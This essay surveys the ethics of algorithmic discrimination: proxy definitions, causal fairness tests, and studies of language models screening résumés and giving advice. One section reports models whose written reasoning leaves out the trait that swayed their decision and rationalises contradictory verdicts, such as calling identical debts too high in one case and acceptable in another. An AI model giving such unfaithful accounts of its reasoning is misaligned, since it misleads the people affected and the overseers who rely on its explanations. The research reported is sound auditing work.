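According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, bias can enter at any stage from framing the problem to deployment. Different organizations often control different stages. In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished bias that already exists in society, bias that comes from technical constraints, and bias that emerges only when people use a system. The developer is best placed to deal with technical bias and to test for bias the program has absorbed from society. Emergent bias is more often the employer's responsibility. For example, an employer that buys a screening program built for office jobs and uses it to choose engineers has created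 a risk that the developer may never have had a chance to test.

The developer may be seriously at fault for selling an untested program, and the employer just as much at fault for using it without asking how it had been tested. Blaming one does not reduce the blame on the other. But they have different relationships to the candidate, who applied to the employer, trusted it to read her application, and may never have heard of the developer. The employer cannot get rid of its obligation to her by buying software, although it may have met that obligation if it reasonably relied on the developer's test results. If those results were false, the developer has wronged the employer as well.

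The tenant's position is simpler when the company that trained the chatbot also runs it. That company deals with her directly and can find out how the chatbot uses guesses about people's backgrounds. It would have less excuse for not knowing than an employer that bought a finished product.

### Meaning and rules

Hellman's theory that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people does not require a motive, so it seems well suited to software. It is hard to apply to the screener, though, because nobody can see it sort people by sex. We have to ask what people would think of the employer if they found out.

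According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea Sangiovanni holds that indirect discrimination expresses disregard or indifference towards the groups it disadvantages. Observers might well see indifference in an employer that never checked its software, but they would have little reason to see it in one they knew had checked thoroughly and been unlucky. On this understanding of social meaning, the candidate has a complaint in much the same cases as she would on grounds of negligence.

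A rule can be unjust whatever its drafters intended. A statute that excused women, but not men, from jury service would give women a smaller part in public life, including women who were glad to be excused. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021) proposes a standard for automated decisions that also concerns the principle rather than the motive. Under its "Reasonable Endorsement Test", an action is permissible only if it is allowed by principles that everyone subject to it could reasonably endorse.

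Applying this to the screener requires stating its principle, and a learned program does not come with one. The same program might be described as "Advance the applicants who most resemble successful employees," which sounds acceptable, or as "Give women extra credit in close cases and tell nobody," which does not. The second description is better for this purpose because it includes the feature people would object to. The man who loses his place could reasonably reject that principle. So could the candidate it helps, who may prefer to compete on her record and has no assurance that her sex will help her next time.

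This answer can hold even if the employer did not know the rule was unjust. In *Moreau on Discrimination and Wrong*, Estlund distinguishes wrong conduct from blameworthy conduct. Someone who acts wrongly does not deserve blame if she has an excuse, and ignorance that is not her fault can be one. An employer that applied an unjust rule after careful testing may therefore have wronged the candidate but have a complete excuse. Anyone who thinks that what people ought to do depends on their evidence will say instead that such an employer did nothing wrong.

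Moreau goes further and holds that discrimination can wrong a person even when the conduct is justified. Estlund asks what it means to be wronged if nobody has acted wrongly. In his example, a friend promises to collect you from the airport but stays home with a sick child. On Moreau's approach, the friend has justifiably violated your right. Estlund finds it more natural to say that the promise had an exception for such cases and that you have nothing to forgive. He adds that paying compensation does not prove a wrong occurred, because the law sometimes imposes strict liability on people who have broken no requirement.

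If Estlund is right, the candidate has a complaint only if some agent wronged her, though that agent may be blameless. Once the employer found out what happened, it might still have to tell her and fix the program. Those duties could arise because it used the program, even if she had no complaint before then.

### Handing over the decision

Eggert suggests that the wrong may lie in giving the decision to a machine at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her idea of "moral receptiveness", the ability to appreciate the moral side of one's actions. This includes recognizing moral considerations, reasoning about how they bear on one another, and wanting to get the decision right. Eggert argues that people owe it to each other to entrust moral judgements only to agents with this ability, which is also why nobody would appoint a psychopath as a judge.

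On this view, the employer wrongs applicants by handing the shortlist over to a program, whether or not the program then relies on sex and whether or not anyone could have discovered that it did. This answer depends less than any other on what the employer knew. But it cannot explain what is wrong with relying on sex, because it implies that a program that looked only at qualifications would be equally objectionable.

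It is also unclear whether hiring needs a morally receptive decision-maker. Eggert thinks one may be essential in criminal sentencing but unnecessary for sorting recycling, and leaves open where the line falls. A lottery among qualified applicants can be fair even though it has no moral receptiveness. The employer that used the screener may therefore have erred by using a method it did not understand, rather than by leaving out a human being.

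People who have the capacity do not always use it well. Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges departed from an algorithm's bail recommendations more often for Black defendants, imposing cash bail that the algorithm had not recommended. Eggert replies to such examples that we should not entrust serious moral decisions to every human being either. That is fair, but an employer has to choose among the recruiters and programs available to it.

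Eggert was writing about systems built for narrow tasks. A language model that reads applications can point out that sex should not affect a shortlist and discuss why, which at least resembles recognizing a moral consideration and reasoning about it. It is much harder to establish whether the model wants to decide well, and philosophers who deny that AI systems can be moral agents often argue that agency requires consciousness. If a model had moral receptiveness, Eggert's complaint about handing over the decision would no longer apply. Premise 2 of the objection would also be in doubt, because a system that can appreciate moral reasons can also act for bad ones.

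## What counts as relying on a protected attribute

An employer can't tell from its application form whether its screening program uses sex. Even if the form has no field for sex, machine learning can recreate the attribute from other data, as Tschantz (2022) points out in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*. A program may also receive a field for sex and give it no weight.

Many features that correlate with sex also have an innocent use. Schwöbel and Remmers give the example of an engineering degree, which a job may require and more men than women hold in many countries. An employer that asks for the degree is not obviously relying on sex, but one whose program guesses applicants' sex from their first names is. To explain the difference, we need an account of when one feature is a proxy for another. Hellman (2025) writes in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that computer scientists, lawyers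 and philosophers have worried about this "proxy problem" for some time.

### Four accounts of a proxy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four accounts and uses two main examples. In one, a lender's software learns that ZIP codes predict who will repay a loan, but ZIP codes also correlate with race because housing is segregated. In the other, a hiring program marks down graduates of five women's colleges because few of those colleges' past graduates had succeeded as software engineers.

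On the simplest account, statistical fit, a feature is a proxy for a trait if the two are strongly correlated. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for a job, half of them women, and that 50 attended women's colleges. All 50 are women, so a program that penalizes applicants for attending these colleges hurts only women. But they make up only 10% of the women who applied. Knowing that an applicant did not attend such a college tells us almost nothing about that person's sex, because 450 of the other 950 applicants (47%) are women. The account has to specify whether a feature counts as a proxy when having it strongly predicts the trait but lacking it tells us little.

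The US Supreme Court faced the same pattern in *Feeney* in 1979. Massachusetts gave veterans preference for civil service jobs when almost all veterans were men. The court declined to treat veteran status as a proxy for sex, partly because the non-veterans included men as well as women.

On the information-value account, a feature is a proxy if it predicts the outcome only because it correlates with the protected trait. A ban on using sex would achieve little if employers could use a feature that was useful only as a stand-in for sex. If women's colleges teach computer science as well as other colleges do, an employer learns nothing useful from attendance except the applicant's sex, so attendance is a proxy no matter how few women attended. ZIP codes, the standard example of a proxy, don't count as one on this account. They also reflect wealth and income, so they would help predict repayment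 even among applicants of the same race. A defender of the account could instead ask how much of a feature's predictive value comes from the trait, but would then have to choose a threshold.

Under the explanatory account, a feature is a proxy if it picks out a group because of past injustice against that group. ZIP codes qualify, since housing discrimination helped create residential segregation. Women's colleges arguably do too, because many of them opened when leading colleges refused to admit women. A candidate's first name is among the best indicators of sex a program could use, but it does not qualify, because names indicate sex as a result of parents' choices, which are not an injustice.

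On the last account, a feature is a proxy only if someone deliberately uses it to select for or against people with the trait. *Feeney* partly reflects this view, since the court found no evidence that Massachusetts had adopted the preference to exclude women. For a system that helps people, it matters whether the intention has to be hostile. An employer that recruits at women's colleges to hire more women is selecting by sex on purpose, but not to hurt anyone. Among legal scholars, Sonja Starr and Deborah Hellman argue that institutions may use neutral traits in this way to increase racial diversity, while Brian Fitzpatrick disagrees.

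| Account | ZIP code in lending | Women's colleges in hiring | The candidate's first name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical fit | Yes, where housing is segregated | Only if a one-way fit is enough | Yes |
| Information value | No | Yes, if the teaching is equally good | Yes |
| Past injustice | Yes | Arguably | No |
| Intention | Only if someone chose it for this purpose | Only if someone chose it for this purpose | Only if someone chose it for this purpose |

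Defining a proxy by statistical fit can cover all three examples if a one-way fit is enough, but the definition then covers far too much. A program with enough information about applicants could predict almost any trait from all of it combined, so nearly every trained model would count as using a proxy.

### Looking inside the program

Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, look for proxies in a program's intermediate calculations as well as its inputs. They divide the program into two parts, one of which passes its result to the other. The program has "proxy use" of an attribute if there is some way of dividing it such that

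1. the result of the first part is strongly associated with the attribute, and
2. changing that result can change the final output.

The first part of the screener might use the candidate's name and rowing to classify her as a woman, and the second part might then add the extra credit. Feature attributions score only the inputs, so they would show that her name and rowing mattered but not that the program had combined them to infer her sex.

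To measure association, Datta and colleagues use

*d*(*X*, *Z*) = 1 − [*H*(*X*|*Z*) + *H*(*Z*|*X*)] / *H*(*X*, *Z*),

where *X* is the intermediate result and *Z* is the attribute. *H*(*X*|*Z*) is the uncertainty that remains about *X* when we know *Z*, and *H*(*X*, *Z*) is the total uncertainty about both. The score is 1 if each determines the other and 0 if they are unrelated. Because the formula counts uncertainty in both directions, it does not condemn every program with informative inputs. But in the example of 1,000 applicants, attending a women's college scores only about 0.04. A program that marked down every such graduate would barely register, although it would hurt only women.

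Their measure of influence is the chance that the output changes if we replace one person's intermediate result with that of another person chosen at random. Because this is an average over everyone, the screener's guess about sex might have an influence of 1% if it matters only in close cases, even though it decided whether the candidate got an interview. An auditor who ignored influences that small would miss her case.

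Proxy use is a matter of procedure because a program can use a proxy for a protected attribute without this showing in its overall results. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that infers race from ZIP codes and hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably refuse. Suppose that 100 white and 100 Black people apply, and half of each group are keen. The bank approves the keen applicants from white districts and the reluctant ones from Black districts. It approves 50 people in each group, which satisfies demographic parity, but it has used race in every decision.

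Datta and colleagues also prove that no definition based only on how inputs relate to outputs can satisfy four plausible principles about use. For example, a lender might score applicants on their payment records, which in this town are unrelated to race. Its program also adds ten points for white applicants and subtracts ten points for anyone in a white ZIP code. These are the same people, so the two adjustments cancel out.

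1. The program receives race as an input, and changing that input alone would change the score. So it uses race.
2. The lender replaces the race field with a guess based on ZIP code that is always right. The program still uses race, because it uses a perfect substitute.
3. The two adjustments now always cancel out. A program that ignored ZIP codes would produce the same scores, and ignoring an input that makes no difference cannot affect whether a program uses race.
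4. But that program sees only payment records, which contain no information about race. So it does not use race.

Step 4 contradicts the earlier steps. Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by defining use by how a program is written, so two programs with identical outputs can differ in whether they use race. Thomsen gives a human example of this puzzle, in which Adam has two attitudes towards Arab people that cancel out when he invites Fatima to his study group. Anyone who thinks Fatima has no complaint will probably say the same of the lender's applicants. That would be a reason to reject this definition as an account of what wrongs people, even if it correctly describes what programs do.

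In an experiment with the Adult income data, Datta and colleagues removed sex from the inputs and trained a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no tests. The most influential test used relationship status, which included the values "husband" and "wife". They also examined the promotion rule that New Haven, Connecticut, applied to 118 firefighters. The whole rule had an association with race of 0.044, but the parts for lieutenants and captains had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. These numbers are low partly because the prediction worked in only one direction, as with the women's colleges. Passing the lieutenant test perfectly predicted that a firefighter was not from a minority, but failing it did not predict that he was.

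Datta and colleagues leave it to a human judge to decide whether a proxy use is acceptable. The judge might, for instance, allow a lender to consider unemployment even though it correlates with sex. Their method requires access to the program's code, and they tested it on fairly simple models. A chatbot's guess that a tenant grew up abroad is an intermediate result too, but a language model's computation is not divided into readable steps, so researchers have to look for the guess in the model's internal activity.

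### Imagining a different trait

Counterfactual fairness, one of the causal rules discussed earlier for college admissions, can also serve as a test of reliance. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as follows. Let *a* be a person's actual group, *a*′ another group, and *x* her other observed features. A program is fair if, for every possible decision *y*,

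P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = *y* | *x*, *a*),

where *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the decision she would have received as a member of the other group. To calculate this, we need a model of what causes what. We first use the person's actual record to estimate her background characteristics, then change her group in the model, and finally work out how her other features and the decision would change.

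Kusner and colleagues give an example in which aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. People of a certain race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. Suppose a driver's liking for red equals her aggressiveness, plus two points if she belongs to that race. A car insurer that ignores race and charges by liking for red will charge a driver of that race as if she were two points more aggressive than she is. If the insurer knows her race, it can subtract the two points and charge her for her aggressiveness alone.

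Only the insurer that uses race satisfies counterfactual fairness. Its program has proxy use by Datta and colleagues' definition, because race is an input that affects the output, although their human judge could approve that use. So the two tests can give different results for the same program. They give the same result for the bank that hides its use of race, since a keen Black applicant would have got a loan if he had been white and had lived in a white district. They also give the same result for the candidate if her name and team would have been different had she been a man.

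Schwöbel and Remmers list counterfactual fairness among the procedural criteria because it concerns whether the protected attribute causes the decision. But Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that it amounts to an outcome test, because any program that satisfies it also satisfies demographic parity, and any program that satisfies demographic parity needs only a trivial modification to satisfy counterfactual fairness. A reply, *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024), rejects the equivalence. The modification matters in the case of the bank, which approves equal numbers from each group but would have decided differently for many individuals if their race had been different.

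Counterfactual fairness is closer to procedure than demographic parity is, because it concerns what a decision depends on. But it cannot distinguish two programs that reach their results differently if they give everyone the same result in every imagined situation. The lender's program therefore passes if its two adjustments always cancel out.

The test also depends on the causal model. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we must first decide which imagined worlds to consider. If the candidate had been born a boy, he might have chosen a different sport, degree and career and never applied for this job, so we learn little about the employer from that comparison. But if we change only the word "woman" and leave her name and team alone, the screener's score may stay the same even though the sex it inferred for her was decisive.

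### Whether a trait can change on its own

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, think this difficulty goes deeper than choosing the right causal model. Causal models assume modularity, which means we could in principle change each cause without altering how the others work. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex does not fit this assumption, because many of its supposed effects are part of what it is to be a woman or a man in our society.

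They compare sex with being Catholic. A statistician might try to measure the effect of being Catholic while holding fixed whether people attend Mass and believe in the resurrection. But these beliefs and practices help make Catholicism the religion it is, rather than merely resulting from it, just as two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than cause it. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but if we imagine a Catholicism that had never included Mass, it is not clear what we are measuring the effect of.

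Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. This gap arose because more women applied to the more competitive departments, and it disappeared within individual departments. A causal modeller would separate the direct effect of sex on admission from its effect through the choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that people's association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex. If we imagine a world without that association, we learn little about whether admissions are discriminatory in this one.

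They support the argument with an example about earlobes. A college that rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and perhaps unkind, but we would not usually compare this to sex discrimination. It would become comparable if society steered people with attached earlobes away from certain subjects and careers. So a causal model that isolates sex strips away the features that make sex discrimination a special concern.

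If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, there is no sharp boundary between relying on the candidate's sex and relying on features associated with it, such as her rowing. They reply that this does not condemn every employer that asks for an engineering degree, because acting on sex is not always wrong, and we need a moral theory to determine when it is. But on their view, reliance on sex is so common that we learn little from finding it until we have such a theory.

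Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, replies that many tests of discrimination need to change only a signal of a person's race, not the race itself. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, employers received similar résumés with names that sounded either white or Black, and the résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks. The experimenters checked that people recognized the names as signals of race and left out some, such as Maurice and Jerome, that were more common among Black Americans but did not work as signals.

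Weinberger compares race to the authenticity of a painting. Society decides how much authenticity is worth, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original to see how the price changes. But a dealer could label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The label affects the price because buyers take it as evidence of whether the painting is authentic. Similarly, an applicant's race can be a social status distinct from her name or any other sign of it.

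An auditor could test the screener in this way by giving the candidate's résumé a man's name and changing "women's rowing" to "men's rowing". If the score drops, the program responds to signals of sex. The tenant's case is harder to test because signals of her background may appear in everything she writes, and rewording her message might change what she is asking.

Weinberger accepts that the method fails when the signals have no clear limit. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, researchers staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original and wondered why he smiled so much. But audiences may interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's, so copying the gestures exactly did not keep everything else the same. Weinberger also focuses on cases where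 people or institutions detect someone's race, so his method suits a program that guesses applicants' sex better than a lender that uses ZIP codes without working out anyone's race.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, worry that Weinberger has to treat too many features as mere signals of race. If names, universities and social position are only signals, little remains of race except appearance and ancestry, the view that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reject. Mossé and colleagues propose treating race as a more general description of such features, just as "red" describes crimson and scarlet more generally. To test whether redness makes a bird peck at an object, we can change the object from crimson to turquoise. Likewise, we can change someone's race in a model by changing features that make it up.

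However, changing crimson to turquoise affects the bird in the same way as changing scarlet to cyan, while changing "Greg" to "Jamal" on a résumé may have a different effect from changing "Harvard" to "Howard", a historically Black university. Mossé and colleagues accept that deciding which changes count is partly a moral question. They cite *Bostock*, a US Supreme Court case about a man whose employer fired him for being gay. The majority held his attraction to men fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to men. The employer would have kept her, so the majority concluded that it had discriminated by sex. The dissenters held his same-sex attraction fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired.

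### Choosing an account before running a test

Since these tests disagree, an auditor cannot show that a program relied on sex just by reporting that the program failed one of them. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* argues that any empirical test of racial discrimination needs a theory of what race is and a theory of what fair treatment requires. Likewise, anyone who applies a procedural test to an algorithm must first defend an account of reliance. Otherwise, a developer could choose whichever account its program satisfies.

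The choice should depend on why reliance would be wrong. If the candidate's complaint is that the employer judged her as a woman and not on her record, it matters whether the program inferred her sex and used that inference, so Datta and colleagues' definition fits well. If reliance is wrong because it prolongs past injustice, the explanatory account is better, and the lender that uses ZIP codes is a clearer case than the screener. If only bad reasons can make reliance wrong, the intention account fits, and a screener that nobody designed to favour women has not relied on sex in the relevant sense.

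This choice matters a great deal if we change the screener slightly. Suppose it never classifies anyone by sex but gives extra credit for the words "women's rowing" because several successful employees had them on their résumés. The candidate gets the same interview. Few women row, so the words have only a weak two-way association with sex, and by Datta and colleagues' measure there is little proxy use. On the information-value account, the answer depends on whether rowing in a team teaches anything useful for the job. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, women's rowing may be part of the social meaning of sex, so the program may be acting on the candidate's sex without inferring it.

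## What language models do with race, sex and other traits

Researchers have tested dozens of language models by changing a trait on a résumé and checking whether the decision changes. Most of the recent models favoured women and Black candidates. A screener that gives a woman a small, undisclosed advantage is therefore a realistic example, although the evidence comes from simulated hiring, not employers' own systems.

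### A hiring experiment with 29 models

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They used public data on the skills, education and experience each occupation requires to generate 100 candidates for it, and wrote a résumé for each one. They made eight copies of every résumé, one for each combination of sex (male or female), race (Black or white) and disability (reported or not), and stated these traits explicitly in a block near the top. Each model then chose between two different candidates 400 times for each occupation, or 70,800 times in all.

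The two candidates usually differed in their qualifications as well as their traits, so the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

log[P(choose *i*) / P(choose *j*)] = β · (difference in traits) + δ · (difference in qualifications) + λ · (difference in order of presentation).

Among the 20 models that developers had tuned to follow instructions, β for women was 0.119, so these models selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men (*e*^0.119 ≈ 1.13). If a man and a woman had the same record, the woman would be selected about 53 times out of 100. The models selected Black candidates 8% more often than identical white candidates, and disabled candidates 6% less often than identical candidates without a disability. All 20 models favoured women and 18 favoured Black candidates, but they differed in how they treated disability.

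An extra year of education had a coefficient of 0.122, so being a woman had about the same effect as one more year of education. An advantage of that size rarely puts a weak candidate ahead of a strong one, but it can settle a close decision like the one that put the candidate on the shortlist.

The models also gave women more credit for the same skills, so women's advantage grew with skill. An increase of one standard deviation in average skill raised the log odds of selection by 0.19 for a white man without a disability and by 0.32 for an otherwise identical woman. Women without work experience had a smaller advantage than other women (10% instead of 15%), while disabled candidates without work experience faced a larger penalty than other disabled candidates (11% instead of 7%). The models' choices resembled what economists call statistical discrimination, in which an employer uses a person's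 group to estimate abilities it can't observe. Wang, Shen and Thaler leave open whether the implied estimates are accurate.

This complicates the candidate's complaint that the employer owed her a judgement on her record. These models respond strongly to a candidate's record, but they give the same record more weight if it belongs to a woman. An employer could not give her a neutral assessment just by subtracting a bonus for sex at the end.

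### What post-training changes

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then train it further to follow instructions and conform to people's preferences. Wang, Shen and Thaler call this further training alignment. They measured its effect by comparing ten pairs of models, each a base model and an aligned version with the same architecture. Alignment increased the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, making each about five times as large. It increased the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%.

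The table shows how much more or less often all the base models and all the tuned models selected candidates from each group than otherwise identical candidates outside it. The figures for human employers come from a review of 169 experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications and counted the positive responses.

| Group | Base models | Tuned models | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
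| Women | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black candidates | +2% | +8% | −32% |
| Disabled candidates | −3% | −6% | −41% |

The comparison with people is rough. The employers decided whether to answer an application and often had to infer race from a name alone, whereas the models had to pick one of two candidates whose résumés stated their traits. Results for people also vary. In a large experiment with Fortune 500 companies, Black applicants received only about 9% fewer responses.

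How much tuning amplified the role of these traits depends on the measure. The base models hardly responded to the résumés and chose almost at random. Tuning made the traits matter more to who got the job, but it also raised the weight of every qualification, by between 235% and 352%. In the ten pairs, being a woman helped a candidate about as much as 1.2 extra years of education before tuning and 1.3 after. Being disabled hurt a candidate as much as having 1.6 fewer years of education before tuning and 0.9 fewer after.

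The researchers also tried to explain why tuning helped two of the groups and hurt the third. They examined Olmo 3, a family of models whose developer has published the training data. Of 110,295 tuning examples about safety, 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, which mentioned disability 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

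To measure how each trait affected the model's internal activity, they then changed one trait of the first candidate in a pair and recorded how the activity shifted at each layer, counting only the part of the shift that favoured answering "1" over "2". By the last layer, tuning had moved the effect of being a woman by 0.267 towards selection, the effect of being Black by 0.440 towards selection, and the effect of being disabled by 0.083 away from it.

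The last layer is so close to the output that this measurement partly repeats the hiring results. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was also positive, though smaller than the other two. The researchers also did not retrain a model on different examples to see whether its choices changed, so the link to the training data is a conjecture. If that conjecture is right, the advantage for women is a side effect of training models to treat people as equals.

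### Why résumé studies disagree

Job applications seldom state a candidate's race, but they usually include a name. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of profiles that were identical except for the name and asked whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. They used about 6,000 American job adverts and tested each model on 24,024 pairs of typically Black and typically white names. GPT-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, accepted candidates with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, and men 1.9 points more often than women. None of the later models significantly favoured white or male names. Most favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap on either race or sex. Gao and colleagues conclude that the bias reversed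 between generations of models, but they tested only one model from the earlier generation.

A model's decisions can depend on names even when it shows no average gap between Black and white names. With settings that made answers as repeatable as possible, changing the name changed every later model's decision in at least 547 of the 24,024 pairs, or about 2%. Some of these changes favoured the Black name and others the white name, so they partly cancelled out. They may also reflect quirks of particular names rather than race. But if a name decided someone's case because of the race it suggested, that person has the same complaint whether or not the model favoured another race in the next case.

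Removing names from résumés may not help much. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names for jobs in Singapore. They added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies that people there associate with men or women from four ethnic groups. Models asked to identify the candidates' sex and ethnicity from these details scored at least 0.91, where 1 is perfect. They could infer ethnicity from languages and sex from hobbies and activities. In the hiring tests, the 18 models tended to favour Chinese and Caucasian men, unlike in the American studies, where women had the advantage.

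This experiment comes closest to the case of the candidate who rowed for a women's team. But a model that can identify a candidate's sex when asked may not do so when it ranks her, and Datta and colleagues' definition of proxy use requires that it does. The details may also have seemed relevant to the job. Tan and colleagues left out adverts that required a particular language, but a second language can be useful even when it is not required. One of the hobbies they used for men was building custom PCs, which might suggest a useful skill to an employer hiring technicians.

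The wording of a job advert can matter as much as the résumé. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) asked six small models to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. When adverts used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", women averaged 7.53 and men 7.11. When adverts used words such as "competitive" and "decisive", women averaged 6.72 and men 6.85. The two sets of adverts were also for different kinds of job, but most of the drop in women's scores remained when the researchers removed the job titles.

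Race followed a similar pattern. When adverts welcomed applicants from under-represented backgrounds, Black candidates scored 8.45 and white candidates 7.16. When adverts asked for "seamless cultural fit", the scores were 6.25 and 6.16. Kitahara and Yamaguchi say the second kind of advert penalizes non-white candidates, whose scores fell furthest, but Black candidates still scored no lower than white ones. An auditor who tested only one kind of advert would have reached a different conclusion about the same models.

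Models can also favour a group in one decision and not in another. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, on identical résumés with different names or pronouns. The models hired women about 14% more often than men, but most of them offered women less pay. The pay gap was small, at less than three cents in the dollar across all industries. Still, an employer using one of these models for both decisions could hire a woman because of her sex and underpay her for the same reason, and an audit of the shortlist would miss the underpayment.

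A study may also be too small to detect a gap. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) found no significant difference in how often three small, older models hired candidates of different races and sexes. The study used 111 résumés for a single IT job. In a sample of that size, a gap of three percentage points is about three résumés.

Fuentes and Mueller also looked for bias inside the models. To find a direction in a model's internal activity that represents expertise, they averaged the activity on sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average on sentences written by a beginner. Adding this direction while the smallest model assessed candidates raised the hiring rate from 50% to 75%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. They argue that demographic traits can shift this internal estimate of expertise even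 when hiring rates are equal. The method could reveal influences that an audit of decisions would miss, but the differences they found between races and between sexes were not statistically significant.

How much this affects real candidates depends partly on what recruiters do with a model's advice. Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with the help of a simulated AI system that had racial preferences. Participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

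### Whether the stated reasoning mentions the trait

A recruiter might hope to notice the influence of a trait by reading the model's reasoning, since many models can write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested whether this works for seven models in hiring, lending and university admissions. Their method has four steps:

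1. A language model reads a few applications and suggests traits that might affect the decision.
2. It writes two versions of each application, one that emphasizes the trait and one that removes or reverses it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions and writes out its reasoning.
4. The researchers count the trait as an unmentioned influence if it shifts decisions significantly in one direction, but the reasoning cites it as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

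In the lending task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when the application included a sentence identifying them as members of a minority religion. Religion appeared in its reasoning in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the model's reasoning described the applicant's debts as too high in the version it rejected and acceptable in the one it approved.

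In the hiring task, all the unmentioned influences of sex and race favoured women and Black candidates, mostly by about three to five percentage points, and each of the seven models had at least one. These cases closely resemble the screener's, because the trait helps the candidate and the stated reasons leave it out. If a candidate asked why the employer had chosen her, it could show her a page of reasoning about her qualifications that never mentioned the sex or race that had made the difference. The exact sizes of these influences are uncertain, since about a third of those the researchers detected across the three tasks have confidence intervals that include zero.

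In many other cases, the researchers excluded a trait because the reasoning cited it too often, as in most of their tests of sex with Grok 4.1 Fast. But they counted a trait as cited even when the reasoning dismissed it as "not a factor". So if a model's reasoning denied that sex mattered, they would not count sex as an unmentioned influence, even if changing the candidate's sex changed the decision. The study therefore does not show how often the reasoning correctly acknowledged a trait's influence.

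Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. Tan and colleagues found that asking models for a short explanation did not consistently make their choices fairer, and it widened the gaps between groups for some models. In Gerszberg and colleagues' experiment, models that had to give a reason hired 15% to 40% fewer candidates. An employer that adds explanations to make its screener more transparent may therefore select different people.

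### Chatbots that adapt to the user

Changing a trait is harder in a conversation, because users rarely list their traits and nobody can simply set a chatbot's guess about them. Jin and colleagues get around this by changing the cues from which a model might guess. They call the method indirect intervention:

1. Choose two backgrounds, such as American and British.
2. Take a question written in the style of the first.
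3. Rewrite it in the style of the second without changing its meaning.
4. Give both versions to the model and compare the answers.
5. Repeat this with many questions and test whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain.

If the answers have numerical scores, the researchers average the differences between the paired scores. They then randomly flip the signs of these differences thousands of times to see how often chance alone would produce an average as large. If the answers are free text, they score how similar the two answers are and test whether the median similarity falls below a chosen threshold. The threshold matters because a chatbot may give different answers even to the same question. The rewriting may also change a question's meaning.

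Jin and colleagues applied the method to seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, that have since been replaced, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. On 1,650 questions whose answers depend on culture, all seven gave different answers to American and British spellings. In a second test, the models wrote essays in response to 518 prompts in standard American English, African American English or the English of a second-language learner. Jin and colleagues conclude that only Alpaca wrote essays of different quality for different users, although the differences for five other models also met the stated threshold for significance. In a third test, the user professed a belief and then asked about something else. GPT-4 answered correctly about 89% of the time if the belief was true, and about seven percentage points less often if it was false.

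The researchers call personalization good in the first case, bad in the second and mixed in the third. These verdicts follow their question about utility much more closely than their questions about rules and consent. They approve of the first case because the British user gets a more useful answer, although nobody told her about the inference or asked whether she minded. If consent were necessary, the first case would be as open to objection as the tenant's.

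Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, studied advice with more at stake by sending seven chatbots about 120,000 requests for help choosing a university or a neighbourhood in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race, while others only gave hints, such as features of a dialect or a mention of volunteering for an organization that mainly serves Black communities. For each answer, the researchers calculated the average share of students or residents in the recommended places who belonged to the user's race.

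Black, Hispanic and Asian users who stated their race received recommendations with clearly larger shares of people from their own group. Mentioning an organization or interest associated with their group had a smaller effect, and dialect had little or none. White users who stated their race got much the same recommendations as the default ones given to users who didn't. A chatbot that ignored race would therefore not serve everyone equally well, just as a risk score that ignores sex can be less accurate for women than for men.

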